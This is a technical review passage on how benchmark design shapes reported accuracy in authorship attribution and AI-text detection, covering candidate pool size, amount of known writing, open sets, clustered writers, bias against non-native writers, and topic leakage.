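Wang reports two results from other researchers on newer methods. The accuracy of a transformer that produces style embeddings fell from 91% with 10 candidates to 72% with 250, whereas the formula predicts about 59% with 250. The F1 of a language model that received the question in a prompt fell from 0.87 with 10 candidates to 0.63 with 20. If F1 is treated as accuracy, the formula predicts about 0.80 with 20. The formula assumes that adding a candidate does not change the other candidates' scores, which may not hold for a language model that compares all the candidates in a single prompt.

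*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) describes a language-model method for much larger pools, tested on peer reviews, emails and blogs. A simple knockout with groups of ten needs three rounds for 1,000 candidates. If the model picked correctly from ten 87% of the time, the true author would survive all three rounds 66% of the time, assuming every round was equally hard. Later rounds would usually be harder, because the true author would face the winners of other groups.

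### Why accuracy often falls more slowly than predicted

In *A Novel Approach to Authorship Attribution* (2017), Zechner used the frequencies of the 20 most common words and punctuation marks to match users of an Irish web forum to their posts. With 10,000 words on each side of the comparison, accuracy was about 60% for 100 candidates and about 50% for 1,000. The formula, fitted to the result for 100 candidates, predicts 33% for 1,000.

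One likely reason is that some people write much more distinctively than others. Suppose half of the authors have a separation of 5 and the other half a separation of 1. Accuracy is then 54% with 100 candidates and 48% with 1,000, because the distinctive half remain easy to identify and most of the others were already misidentified with 100. If every author had the same separation, an accuracy of 54% with 100 candidates would fall to about 27% with 1,000.

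Two methods can therefore change places when only the number of candidates changes. Let method A have a separation of 2 for every author, and let method B have the uneven separations just described:

| Candidates | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 42% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 48% |

One method can do better on a benchmark with two candidate authors and another on a benchmark with 50. Luyckx and Daelemans's results may include an example. Adding common grammatical words to the trigrams raised accuracy from 37.6% to 42.0% with ten students, but lowered it from 32.4% to 25.5% with 20. The comparison with 20 students used only five random groups, so chance may explain the reversal. However, character n-grams did best in most cases, whatever the number of authors.

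The formula also treats all wrong candidates as equally similar to the true author. Segarra and colleagues found that their method separated Henry James from Washington Irving in all 400 texts of 10,000 words each, but separated Grant Allen from Robert Louis Stevenson only 91% of the time. Investigators rarely get a random list of suspects. Ten colleagues who write the same kind of report may be harder to tell apart than a hundred unrelated bloggers. If so, a benchmark that draws its candidates at random will overstate how well a program would do on such a case.

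### Thousands of bloggers, and the trouble with chance

Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, describe a test with 10,000 bloggers. They took 2,000 words of each blog as known writing and the blog's last 500 words as the anonymous text. Their program counted runs of four characters and named the blogger whose known writing had the most similar counts. It was right for 46% of 1,000 anonymous texts.

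Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested up to 100,000 candidate authors in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. According to the announcement of their results, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), they usually removed three posts from a blog and used a program to rank the blogs the posts might have come from. The correct blog ranked first 20% of the time and in the top 20 35% of the time. When the program matched a whole blog to another blog by the same person, accuracy fell to about 12%.

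Under the formula, 20% accuracy with 100,000 candidates corresponds to a separation of about 3.5, which would give 99% accuracy with two candidates. The same program can therefore appear to fail or to solve the problem, depending on the number of candidates. Under the same formula, the right blog would be among the first 20 guesses about half the time. The observed figure is lower, at 35%, as we would expect if some blogs are easy to identify and many others nearly impossible.

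Dividing accuracy by the chance of a correct guess doesn't make such studies comparable, because the ratio rises with the number of candidates even when the program stays the same. Luyckx and Daelemans's trigram program was 1.6 times better than chance with two students, 3.8 times with ten and 15 times with 145, even though its separation was no better with ten students than with two. The ratio also puts Narayanan and colleagues, at 20,000 times better than chance, ahead of Koppel and colleagues, at 4,600 times, although Koppel and colleagues had the higher accuracy.

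Another common correction subtracts chance from accuracy and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. It errs in the other direction, giving the trigram program 55% with two students, 31% with ten and 10% with 145.

Converting accuracies into separations is better in principle. It gives about 3.7 for the test with 10,000 bloggers and 3.5 for the test with 100,000, so the two look much closer than they do by raw accuracy or the ratio. Even this doesn't show which method is better, because Narayanan and colleagues deliberately excluded features that reveal the subject of a post, while the other method uses runs of four characters, which include pieces of topical words.

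Accuracies can mislead even when there are few candidates. Koppel and colleagues also tried several classifiers on emails by two people, passages by nine novelists and posts by 20 bloggers. Their best accuracies were 84%, 86% and 86%, respectively. The corresponding separations between authors are about 1.4, 2.7 and 3.1, a twofold range despite nearly equal accuracies. The emails were probably the hardest to attribute because some were only one word long.

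### When the true author may be missing

All these accuracies assume a closed set, meaning that the true author is on the list. If the author is on the list only 70% of the time, a program that must always name someone can't be right more than 70% of the time. The program's probabilities usually add up to 100% across the list, so the best match may appear almost certain even when the true author isn't on it.

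A program for an open set needs a threshold below which it names nobody. If the true author is absent, the program makes a false accusation whenever any of the N candidates scores above the threshold, which is more likely when N is larger. Limiting false accusations to 1% of such cases requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average wrong score with one candidate, 3.09 with ten and 4.26 with 1,000. With d = 2, the true author's score exceeds these thresholds 37%, 14% and 1% of the time. Long lists therefore make identification even harder in an open set than in a closed one.

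Koppel and colleagues' program repeats each attribution 100 times, using a random 40% of the features each time, and abstains unless it picks the same candidate often enough. Another candidate may resemble the anonymous text on some features, but the true author should remain the closest match whichever features the program uses. With 1,000 candidates and a threshold of 90 picks out of 100, the program attributed 39.3% of texts to the right author, and 93.2% of the attributions it made were correct.

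The second figure depends on how many texts come from unlisted writers. For every 1,000 texts by listed writers, the program would name an author for about 422, and 393 of those names would be correct. Suppose investigators add 1,000 texts by unlisted writers, and the program wrongly names someone for 5% of them. The share of correct names drops from 93% to 83%, although the program has not changed. Two open-set benchmarks are comparable only if they contain similar shares of texts by unlisted writers.

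The same procedure can also verify authorship. To decide whether two blog posts have the same author, Koppel and colleagues added 25 "impostors", posts by other people that resembled the second post. They accepted a match if the second post was more similar to the first than all the impostors were in at least 11 of 100 trials. This gave the right answer for 87.3% of 1,000 pairs, half of which had the same author. The impostors show how much similarity to expect between posts by different people, which a fixed threshold can't do for every kind of text.

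### Why a good verifier can be a poor attributor

It might seem that the best verifier would also be best at picking an author from a list of candidates. Tyo and colleagues tested this with their BERT-based verifier and the 50 bloggers. They changed how they trained it and measured it on both tasks:

| Training | Verification AUC | Verification accuracy | Attribution macro-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
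| Standard | 0.923 | 82.3% | 67.2% |
| Hard negatives | 0.928 | 82.7% | 72.4% |

A hard negative is a text by a different author that the model nearly mistakes for one by the same author. The second training method updates the model only on the hardest examples in each batch, while the standard method also updates it on pairs that are already easy to separate.

This helps attribution so much more because attribution depends on the highest-scoring wrong candidate, while AUC averages over all of them. As an extreme example, suppose a text has 49 wrong candidates, and the true author always outscores 48 of them but outscores the last, who writes very similarly, only half the time. The true author wins 99.0% of the comparisons, yet the program attributes only 50% of such texts correctly. If training raises the win rate against the similar candidate from 50% to 70%, the share of comparisons won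 rises by just 0.4 points, but attribution accuracy rises by 20 points.

The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same distribution for every wrong candidate. It converts the two AUCs into attribution accuracies of about 42% and 44%, a gain of less than two points, but the actual gain was five. Both estimates are also far too low. For attribution, Tyo and colleagues compared each text with an average of ten texts by each author, which represents a person's style more reliably than the single text in a verification pair.

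Scores for the same text are also correlated. An unusual text may get low similarity scores for every candidate, including its true author. This lowers the AUC, which compares scores across texts, but not attribution accuracy, which depends only on how the candidates rank for each text. If such shifts make up half of the variance, a verifier with an AUC of 0.92 has an attribution accuracy of about 70% with 50 candidates.

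Tyo and colleagues tested the change in training on one dataset, so the size of the gain may differ on others. Their other results on blogs also show that a method can rank very differently on attribution and verification. The n-gram program barely beat guessing at verification, with an AUC of 0.54, but its attribution version scored 72.3%, close to the 75.0% of a BERT classifier trained directly for attribution. The attribution version learns separate weights for each of the 50 authors, while the verifier receives only the differences between two texts and must use one set of weights for everybody.

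### When the candidates are language models

The formula also applies to naming the language model that wrote a text. A program with d = 2 for every model would get 92% right with two generators and 67% with ten. Adding generators to a benchmark doesn't reduce a human-or-machine detector's accuracy in the same way, because it still has only two possible answers. It does, however, have to recognise a wider variety of machine text.

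The penalty returns if the detector runs a separate test for each model, like the one by Radvand and colleagues. A teacher might then have to run 20 such tests on one essay. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, 18% of human essays will fail at least one. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. With d = 2, each test then catches only 10% of its model's texts instead of 37%. The loss would be smaller in practice because real errors are probably correlated, since similar models assign high probability to the same prose.

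The similarity of the generators matters as much as their number. A benchmark might have ten generators that form five pairs of closely related versions. Program A identifies the pair 95% of the time and picks the right version in 60% of those cases, so it names the exact model 57% of the time. Program B identifies the pair 90% of the time and the right version in 75% of those cases, so it names the exact model 67.5% of the time. B scores higher than A if the benchmark requires the exact version, but lower if it requires only the pair. Ten unrelated models would make a very different test, even though the number of candidates is the same.

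Lists of generators also go out of date. A closed-set program trained on last year's models will attribute a new model's text to one of the old ones, which may or may not be related to it. Measuring the effect of the number of generators would require the design that Luyckx and Daelemans used with student writers, in which many random groups are drawn from one large collection. The collection would need texts of the same length on the same tasks from every model, and each group's test should include some texts from models outside the group.

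## Texts per author and the number of different writers

Benchmarks with similar numbers of authors can differ greatly in how much text they include from each one. IMDb62, a collection of film reviews, has 62 authors with about 350,000 words each. CCAT50, a collection of news stories, has 50 authors with about 50,000 words each.

A benchmark's total size combines three quantities that affect the score differently. The amount of known writing per author affects how well a program can learn that person's habits. The number of separate texts per author affects whether the program learns those habits or the peculiarities of one document. The number of different writers affects how likely the score is to hold for writers outside the benchmark.

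### Known writing and the choice of method

Suppose a program compares the average word score of a disputed text of n words with the average over m words of an author's known writing. Both averages scatter, and their variances add up, so the square-root rule becomes

d = δ / (σ × √(1/n + 1/m)).

Adding more known writing makes the average for that writing steadier but doesn't change the average for the disputed text. If the disputed text has 500 words, 500 words of known writing give 71% of the highest possible separation, 5,000 words give 95%, and 50,000 give 99.5%.

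Experiments show a similar levelling off. In *Can Anonymous Posters on Medical Forums be Reidentified?* (2013), F1 rose from 0.50 with 20 training posts to 0.81 with 100, but only to 0.84 with 180. Luyckx and Daelemans raised accuracy on their 13 American students from 27% to about 50% by training on 90% of the writing instead of 10%.

The formula assumes that the program already has a way to score each word. A fine-tuned network must also learn which features matter, so it can keep improving after a simpler program has levelled off. This may explain why the best method for attribution depends on the amount of known writing. The table shows macro-accuracies from Tyo and colleagues, with the datasets ordered by words per author.

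| Dataset | Authors | Texts per author | Words per author | N-grams | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN20 (fan fiction) | 278,000 | 1.6 | 6,000 | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| CMCC (emails, essays, chat and others) | 21 | 36 | 22,000 | 86.5% | 60.3% |
| Guardian (opinion) | 13 | 34 | 36,000 | 100% | 84.2% |
| CCAT50 (news) | 50 | 100 | 50,000 | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Blogs50 | 50 | 1,324 | 160,000 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
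| IMDb62 (film reviews) | 62 | 1,000 | 350,000 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 4,500 | 6 | 420,000 | 57.7% | 59.1% |

Tyo and colleagues conclude that n-grams are the better choice below roughly 50,000 words per author and BERT above roughly 100,000. None of their datasets has between 50,000 and 160,000 words per author, so the point where BERT overtakes n-grams could be anywhere in that range. N-grams lead by 11 to 26 points on the four datasets with the least writing per author, while BERT leads by less than three points on two of the other three and ties on the last.

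They call PAN20 an exception because n-grams win there despite a very large training set. It is an exception only by total word count. Its 1.7 billion words come from so many people that each wrote only about 6,000 on average, so it fits a rule that n-grams win when there are few words per author. An attribution test needs at least two texts by each author, so the people tested must have written more than this average. Even so, a fan fiction writer would need about 13 stories of typical length to reach 50,000 words.

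These datasets also differ in genre, text length and number of authors, any of which could contribute to the pattern. A cleaner test varies the amount of writing within one collection. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Authorship Attribution of Short Texts*, Shrestha, Sierra and colleagues (2017) did this with tweets by 50 authors. They tested two versions of a convolutional network, which detects distinctive patterns in short stretches of text. One version took single characters as input and the other took pairs. They compared the network with character n-gram counts and a recurrent network.

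| Tweets per author | Convolutional, single characters | Convolutional, pairs | N-gram counts | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.2% | 54.2% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 61.7% | 61.3% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| 500 | 71.7% | 72.4% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 1,000 | 75.7% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 64.5% |

The convolutional network beats the n-gram counts at every size, and by a wider margin when there are few tweets. At 140 characters or less per tweet, 1,000 tweets come to about 25,000 words at most, so by the rule for BERT, the counts should have won throughout. The rule therefore does not hold for neural networks in general. Of the two convolutional versions, the one that reads pairs does worse with few tweets and better with many, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to its having more parameters to train.

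Later work supports part of the rule. In *ALMs*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) fine-tuned a separate language model on each candidate's writing and attributed the disputed text to the candidate whose model predicted it best. This method scored 83.6% on Blogs50, almost nine points more than BERT in the table above, and 74.9% on CCAT50, slightly less than the n-grams. The neural method again had its advantage on the dataset with more known writing. But researchers select the "top" 50 bloggers in different ways, as Tyo and colleagues point out, so the two blog results may cover different people.

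In verification, the better method also depends on the total number of training pairs from all writers. Kiefer and colleagues repeatedly halved the training data for their best fine-tuned language model. Its F1 fell from 0.83 with 80,000 pairs to 0.79 with 10,000, 0.71 with 5,000 and 0.52 with 2,500. The best established method, a ready-made style embedding that needs only a threshold, averaged 0.74, which the fine-tuned model beat with 10,000 pairs but not with 5,000.

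A program that does not learn each author separately can do well with very little writing per author. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested ready-made models on the ten-language benchmark that Wang's survey cites, which averages 2.78 texts per writer. The best model ranked the right author in the top five 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for character n-grams. In Arabic, the n-grams were narrowly ahead.

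None of these later studies compared a current language model with n-grams while varying the number of words per author in a fixed collection, so the limits of 50,000 and 100,000 words are best treated as a rule of thumb for the programs that Tyo and colleagues tested.

### One long text or many short ones

Ten thousand words from one essay are less informative about an author than ten thousand words from twenty essays, because each text has its own text-wide shift in word scores. If these shifts again have a standard deviation of τ, the average over k texts with m words in total has a variance of

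τ²/k + σ²/m.

A longer text reduces only the second term, while additional texts reduce both. In the earlier example, text-wide shifts made up a tenth of the variance at 50 words. With an 800-word disputed text and 10,000 words of known writing, d in that example is about 2.0 if the known writing is a single document and about 2.5 if it is twenty.

*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that every method attributed excerpts from novels more accurately when other parts of the same novel had been in the training data than when the whole novel was new. Some of what the programs had learned was therefore specific to the book. The same may be true of Luyckx and Daelemans's program, which they trained and tested on fragments of the same essays from the PERSONAE collection. It might have been less accurate on a second essay by the same student.

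How an author's words are divided into texts also affects some methods directly. Wang describes LUAR, a style-embedding model that combines fixed-length excerpts from an author's texts into one list of numbers. LUAR represents a candidate with one long document differently from a candidate with many short messages, even if the total number of words is the same.

### Unbalanced collections

In many collections, a few people wrote far more than the rest. The full blog collection that Tyo and colleagues used averages 37 posts per author with a standard deviation of 90, which is possible only if some authors posted hundreds of times. A program trained on such data learns more about the prolific authors and also learns that they are more likely to have written any given text.

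Suppose one author wrote 90% of the texts and another wrote 10%, with a separation, d, of 2 standard deviations. To minimise total errors, the program should move its threshold from the midpoint by ln(9)/d, or 1.1 standard deviations, in favour of the prolific author.

| Threshold | Prolific author | Other author | Accuracy | Macro-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
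| Shifted | 98% | 46% | 93% | 72% |

Shifting the threshold raises accuracy by nine points and lowers macro-accuracy by twelve, although the program extracts the same evidence from the texts either way. Two research groups using different metrics could therefore rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders if only one of the programs shifts its threshold.

The two measures also differ for a program that always names the most common author. On 58 texts from a Romanian collection, *CHiPS* (2026) reports an accuracy of 15.5% and a macro-accuracy of 10% for such a program.

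Macro-accuracy gives every author equal weight, but it cannot make up for a shortage of training data. Wang describes Barber's audit of a study that applied Segarra and colleagues' function-word networks to early modern plays. Barber found that accuracy was only 31% for George Chapman and 44% for Ben Jonson, who have small bodies of work in the collection. The study had also claimed a 23-fold difference between Shakespeare and Marlowe in the number of word pairs that only one of them used, but the difference disappeared when Barber compared equal amounts of text.

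One remedy is to adjust the training samples. Luyckx and Daelemans cite a 2007 study by Stamatatos that got the best results by cutting the scarcer authors' writing into many short samples and the prolific authors' into fewer, longer ones. Another is to limit the number of texts per person, as *AuthBench* does. This prevents prolific writers from dominating the test, but it also removes the large amounts of known writing that a method such as BERT needs, so the benchmark may still favour one type of program.

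### How far a result carries over to other writers

A program that misattributes one post by a blogger with an unusual style will probably misattribute others by the same person. A thousand posts by ten people are therefore weaker evidence of the program's accuracy than a thousand posts by a thousand people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty of a test score when the items come in related groups, or clusters. It starts with the variance for independent items and adds a term for every pair in the same cluster.

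Suppose a test has n texts, with m by each writer. Let s² be the variance of a single result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between two results for the same writer. If the results were independent, their average would have a variance of s²/n. Each text also shares its writer with m − 1 others, which gives n(m − 1) additional terms of ρs²/n² each. The total is

(s²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

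Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by it gives the number of independent texts that would carry the same information. With 10 authors, 100 texts each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 texts count as about 92. The table shows the resulting margin of error (at 95% confidence) for an accuracy of 90%.

| Writers | Texts per writer | Total texts | Equivalent independent texts | Margin of error |
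|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | ±6.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | ±5.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Collecting ten times as many texts from the same ten people barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of writers divided by ρ, a limit of 100 here. The margins for ten writers are also slightly too narrow, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes many clusters. The appropriate multiplier for ten clusters is 2.26, which raises ±6.1 to about ±7.

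A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. At 90% accuracy, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about nine points in accuracy between authors. The tweet experiments suggest a higher value. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that 15 of their 50 accounts behaved like bots, for example by posting a headline followed by a link. When they removed these accounts, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.3%, even though attribution should be easier with fewer candidates. If the network had attributed every bot tweet correctly, it would have been right on only about 66% of the others. This difference alone implies a correlation of about 0.13, before counting any differences among the human authors.

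Miller measured the effect on tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error became 1.10 times as large. These ratios correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.5 and 0.1 between scores on questions about the same passage. Researchers can make the same correction for authorship benchmarks if the published results include an anonymous label for each writer. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations.

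The wider margin applies when we want to know how well a program would do with writers who aren't in the benchmark. An investigator who has exactly ten suspects and a benchmark made from those suspects' writing can use the narrower margin.

To compare two programs, Miller recommends analyzing the differences between their results on the same items, because this cancels out difficulties that both programs share. These differences can still cluster by writer. BERT's lead on Blogs50 is 2.7 points, averaged over 50 bloggers. If that lead had a standard deviation of 15 points across bloggers, its standard error would be 15/√50, or 2.1 points, and chance could easily explain the lead.

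The large number of pairs in a verification benchmark can obscure how few writers it includes. According to *AuthBench*, the 2022 PAN contest had 22,700 pairs from 112 authors, so the average author appeared in about 400 pairs. A pair of texts by different authors belongs to both authors' clusters, so the simple formula is only an approximation.

### The people behind the human texts

The false-positive rate of an AI-text detector depends on who wrote the human texts. Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 human texts. If 1,000 people wrote one each, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If ten people wrote 100 each, and the detector's mistakes depend entirely on who is writing, there are only ten independent cases, and we can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 26%.

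Even a sample with many writers may be unrepresentative if they all come from a single source. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on school essays, blogs, news articles and short messages. For each of about 208,000 human texts, they had GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 write a version with the same content. Two of the detectors, Desklib and E5, are fine-tuned classifiers. Radar's developers trained it alongside a program that paraphrases machine text. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses together with known machine text. The table shows false-positive rates for three groups, calculated from the share of human texts that each detector recognised as human.

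| Human texts | Desklib | E5 | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays by girls | 16% | 83% | 34% | 85% |
| Blog posts by people in their twenties | 12% | 61% | 78% | 3% |
| Politically neutral news | 11% | 97% | 1% | 17% |

Desklib has the lowest false positive rate on essays, ZipPy on blogs and Radar on news, so which detector looks safest for human writers depends on which of these sources a benchmark includes. A low rate can also come from a threshold that suits the source badly. Basu and colleagues used each detector's default threshold throughout. ZipPy caught only 1% of the machine-written blog posts and Radar only 5% of the machine-written news, so both classified nearly everything from those sources as human.

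### Non-native writers of English

The best-known dispute about the human-written texts in these tests concerns people who write English as a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to a summary by Basu and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. The proposed explanation is that learners use more predictable wording, which many detectors treat as a sign of a language model.

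With 91 independent essays, a rate of about 50% has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so chance cannot explain such a result if the true false-positive rate is low. The small sample is a more serious problem for generalising, because all the essays come from one exam. Results might differ for other learners who write longer texts or write for another purpose.

*BAID* has a much larger sample, with 3,996 school essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. It allows a direct comparison of false-positive rates:

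| Detector | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| E5 | 80% | 76% |
| Radar | 37% | 35% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four detectors appear to flag learners more often, but only Desklib's result is convincing. Radar's gap is only two points, and other figures in the same paper contradict the table for E5 and ZipPy. Basu and colleagues also report each detector's precision on machine-written text. Because there are equal numbers of human and machine texts, we can recalculate the false-positive rate from precision and recall. For E5, this gives 69% for learners and 81% for other students, the reverse of the order in the table. ZipPy's order also reverses, while the recalculated rates for Desklib and Radar match the table to within about a point.

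A high error rate among learners does not by itself demonstrate bias. E5 and ZipPy flag more than half of the learners' essays, as Liang and colleagues found for the detectors they tested, but they also flag most essays by other students. Bias is a difference between groups, so a test for bias needs a comparison group that wrote under the same conditions.

Desklib's eight-point gap has a margin of error of about two points if the essays are independent. Basu and colleagues count documents rather than writers, so readers cannot check whether some students contributed several essays. They also do not report matching the two groups by essay length. If learners wrote shorter essays, length could explain some of the gap, since a fixed threshold can produce more false positives on short texts.

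The size of such a gap also depends on the threshold. In the two-curve model, false-positive rates of 15% for other students and 23% for learners mean that the learners' average score is about 0.3 standard deviations closer to the machine texts. At a stricter threshold that flags 1% of the other students' essays, the same shift would produce a rate of 2.1% for learners. The gap would shrink from eight percentage points to about one, but learners would be twice as likely as other students to be falsely accused, up from one and a half times as likely.

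## Topic and genre mistaken for authorship

Suppose a newspaper has a court reporter and a football reporter, and a researcher trains a program on 100 articles by each. The program could tell their new articles apart almost perfectly by counting words such as "judge" and "goal", without detecting either reporter's writing habits. On a benchmark where every journalist covers one beat, a topic classifier would pass as an authorship detector.

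Topic is what a text is about. Genre is the conventional form it takes, such as a novel, an opinion column or a product review. In linguistics, register is the way language varies with the situation, including purpose, audience and medium. Authorial style consists of the choices a writer makes repeatedly across texts.

Topic, genre and authorial style are easier to define separately than to measure separately. Wang points out that someone who often writes about theatre will use the letter pair "th" more than usual, so a program that counts letter pairs will favour that person as the author of other texts about theatre. Function words also vary with topic. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic, and one journalist wrote the longer sentences about culture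 while the other did so about politics. Genre can affect word use more than the writer does. In an early study of common words that Wang cites, crime fiction by different writers grouped together, while one crime writer's literary criticism fell outside that group.

### How topic adds to a score

In the two-curve model, let a be the part of the separation d that comes from the reporters' habits, and t the part that comes from their topics. If both reporters keep to their beats in the test, d = a + t. If both write about something new, such as gardening, topic is not evidence for either of them, and d = a. If they swap beats, topic is evidence for the wrong reporter, and d = a − t. The accuracy is Φ(d/2) in each case.

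| Program | a | t | Usual beats | New topic | Swapped beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on habits | 3 | 1 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| Relies on both equally | 2 | 2 | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| Relies only on topic | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

All three programs are equally accurate as long as the reporters keep to their beats, so a benchmark of that kind cannot rank the programs.

### Holding out a topic or a genre

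The most common remedy is to train on some topics and test on another. This requires authors who wrote on several topics, and labels for those topics. Of the nine datasets that Tyo and colleagues list, only four can be used to test on an unseen topic, and only two on an unseen genre. Those two are among the smallest: one covers 13 Guardian columnists and the other 21 students.

*Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples* (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, 2009) describes experiments with the student collection, in which each student produced texts in six genres, including essays, emails, chat and recorded interviews, on each of six topics. Because every student covered every combination, neither topic nor genre identifies the author. Wang reports 94% accuracy when training on five topics and testing on the sixth, and 82% when doing the same with genres. Changing the genre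 therefore produced three times as many errors as changing the topic. Both figures are far above the 5% expected from guessing, but they come from a small group of undergraduates answering set questions.

The score also depends on how varied the training topics are. Sapkota and colleagues, whose results Wang summarises, used the same student collection and gave their program four documents per author. In one genre, its accuracy on an unseen topic was 18.8% when the four documents shared a topic and 26.4% when they covered several. The same program can therefore score differently on two benchmarks that hold out the same topic.

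### Topics that are new in name only

PAN's 2021 contest held out topics on a large scale by taking its test pairs from fandoms (the books, films or series that the stories borrow from) and authors that were absent from the training data. The best AUC was still 0.987. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, argue that such fandoms often share topics with the training data despite having different names, which they call topic leakage. When they divided random selections of PAN's fandoms into training and test sets, *X-Men: Evolution* could end up in one and *X-Men: The Movie* in the other.

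To reduce this leakage, they represented each fandom by the average embedding of its stories. They started with the fandom least similar to the rest, then repeatedly added the one with the lowest leakage score until they had 70. A fandom's leakage score is its average similarity to the fandoms already chosen multiplied by its highest similarity to any of them. The closest pair of training and test fandoms then had a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the random selections.

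They also built a deliberately bad verifier that ignores the most frequent words, which include most grammatical words, and compares two stories only by the words that remain. From "The dogs and cats are running in the garden", it would keep "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". This verifier had an AUC of 0.961 on the random selections and 0.950 on the carefully chosen fandoms.

The small difference suggests that leakage between training and test data explains little of the program's success. A verifier can also exploit topic within a test pair by matching two stories that mention the same characters, even if it has never seen that fandom before. Wang notes that same-author pairs in PAN's fan-fiction contests were more similar in topic than different-author pairs, so this strategy would often work. Some of the remaining words may reflect style, since writers differ in their choice of nouns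 and verbs.

The choice of fandoms also affected the ranking. Sawatphol and colleagues made five random selections of 70 fandoms and ranked five verifiers on each. Character n-grams had a better average rank than compression on two selections, a worse one on two, and the same one on the fifth. The neural network that had won PAN's contest came last every time, probably because the smaller selections gave it too little training data.

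In 2022, PAN's organisers replaced fan fiction with pairs of texts from different genres, such as an essay and an email, and in 2023 they added transcribed speech. Scores were much lower. Wang reports that one verifier had an AUC of 0.80 on written texts but only 0.53 on the official 2023 test. Another scored 0.888 on pairs of essays and emails and 0.535 on pairs of interviews and emails, although the 0.888 is unreliable because some test material overlapped with the training data. The change of genre is probably not the only reason for the drop from 0.987, since the later contests also offered far fewer writers to learn from.

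### Swapping the topics

A harder test reverses the link between author and topic. The simplest version of the design by Altakrori and colleagues has two authors and two topics. The program is trained on Anna's articles on politics and Ben's on society, then has to attribute Anna's articles on society and Ben's on politics. A program that relies only on style gets everything right, one that relies only on topic gets everything wrong, and one that has learned nothing gets half right.

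When a test has only two candidate authors, every wrong answer is the other author, so we can't tell whether topic caused the error. Altakrori and colleagues therefore used two groups of six Guardian columnists. In training, everyone in the first group writes on one topic and everyone in the second group on another, and the groups swap topics for the test. If the program picks the wrong author from the true author's group, it has probably failed to distinguish two styles. If it picks someone from the other group, it may have relied on topic.

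| Method | Accuracy, held-out topic | Accuracy, swapped topics | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 71.0% | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Word n-grams | 77.7% | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% |
| Word n-grams, rare words masked | 77.9% | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| BERT, one model per author | 71.1% | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% |

Part-of-speech n-grams are sequences of grammatical categories, such as article, adjective, noun. They score almost seven points below word n-grams when the topic is new, but more than nine points above them when topics are swapped. They match BERT on a new topic and beat it by 20 points after the swap, so the usual cross-topic test, which uses a new topic, did not reveal a large difference between part-of-speech n-grams and BERT.

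The types of error help to explain this. Each text has five wrong candidates in the author's own group and six in the other, so about 55% of errors would fall in the other group if they were unrelated to topic. The actual share is 59% for part-of-speech n-grams, 79% for word n-grams and over 80% for BERT. Masking the rare words halves the number of errors in the other group but doesn't change the number within the author's own group, as expected if those words mainly carry topic. BERT's low accuracy may also be due to the small number of articles, about ten per topic for each columnist.

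Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, ran a two-author version with much more text. They used fan fiction, with fandoms as topics. The programs they compared all counted runs of three characters but combined the counts differently. They trained each program on 200 extracts of 500 words per author, with one author's extracts all from one fandom and the other's all from a second. They then tested the programs on new extracts with the same pairing and on extracts with the fandoms swapped.

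| Program | Usual fandoms | Swapped fandoms | New fandom, predicted | New fandom, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | – | 91.7% |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 50.6% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Support vector machine, rare words masked | 97.2% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 94.8% |

Naive Bayes, which treats each count as independent evidence, falls from a perfect score to slightly worse than guessing. The masked program has the lowest accuracy of the four on the usual fandoms and the highest after the swap.

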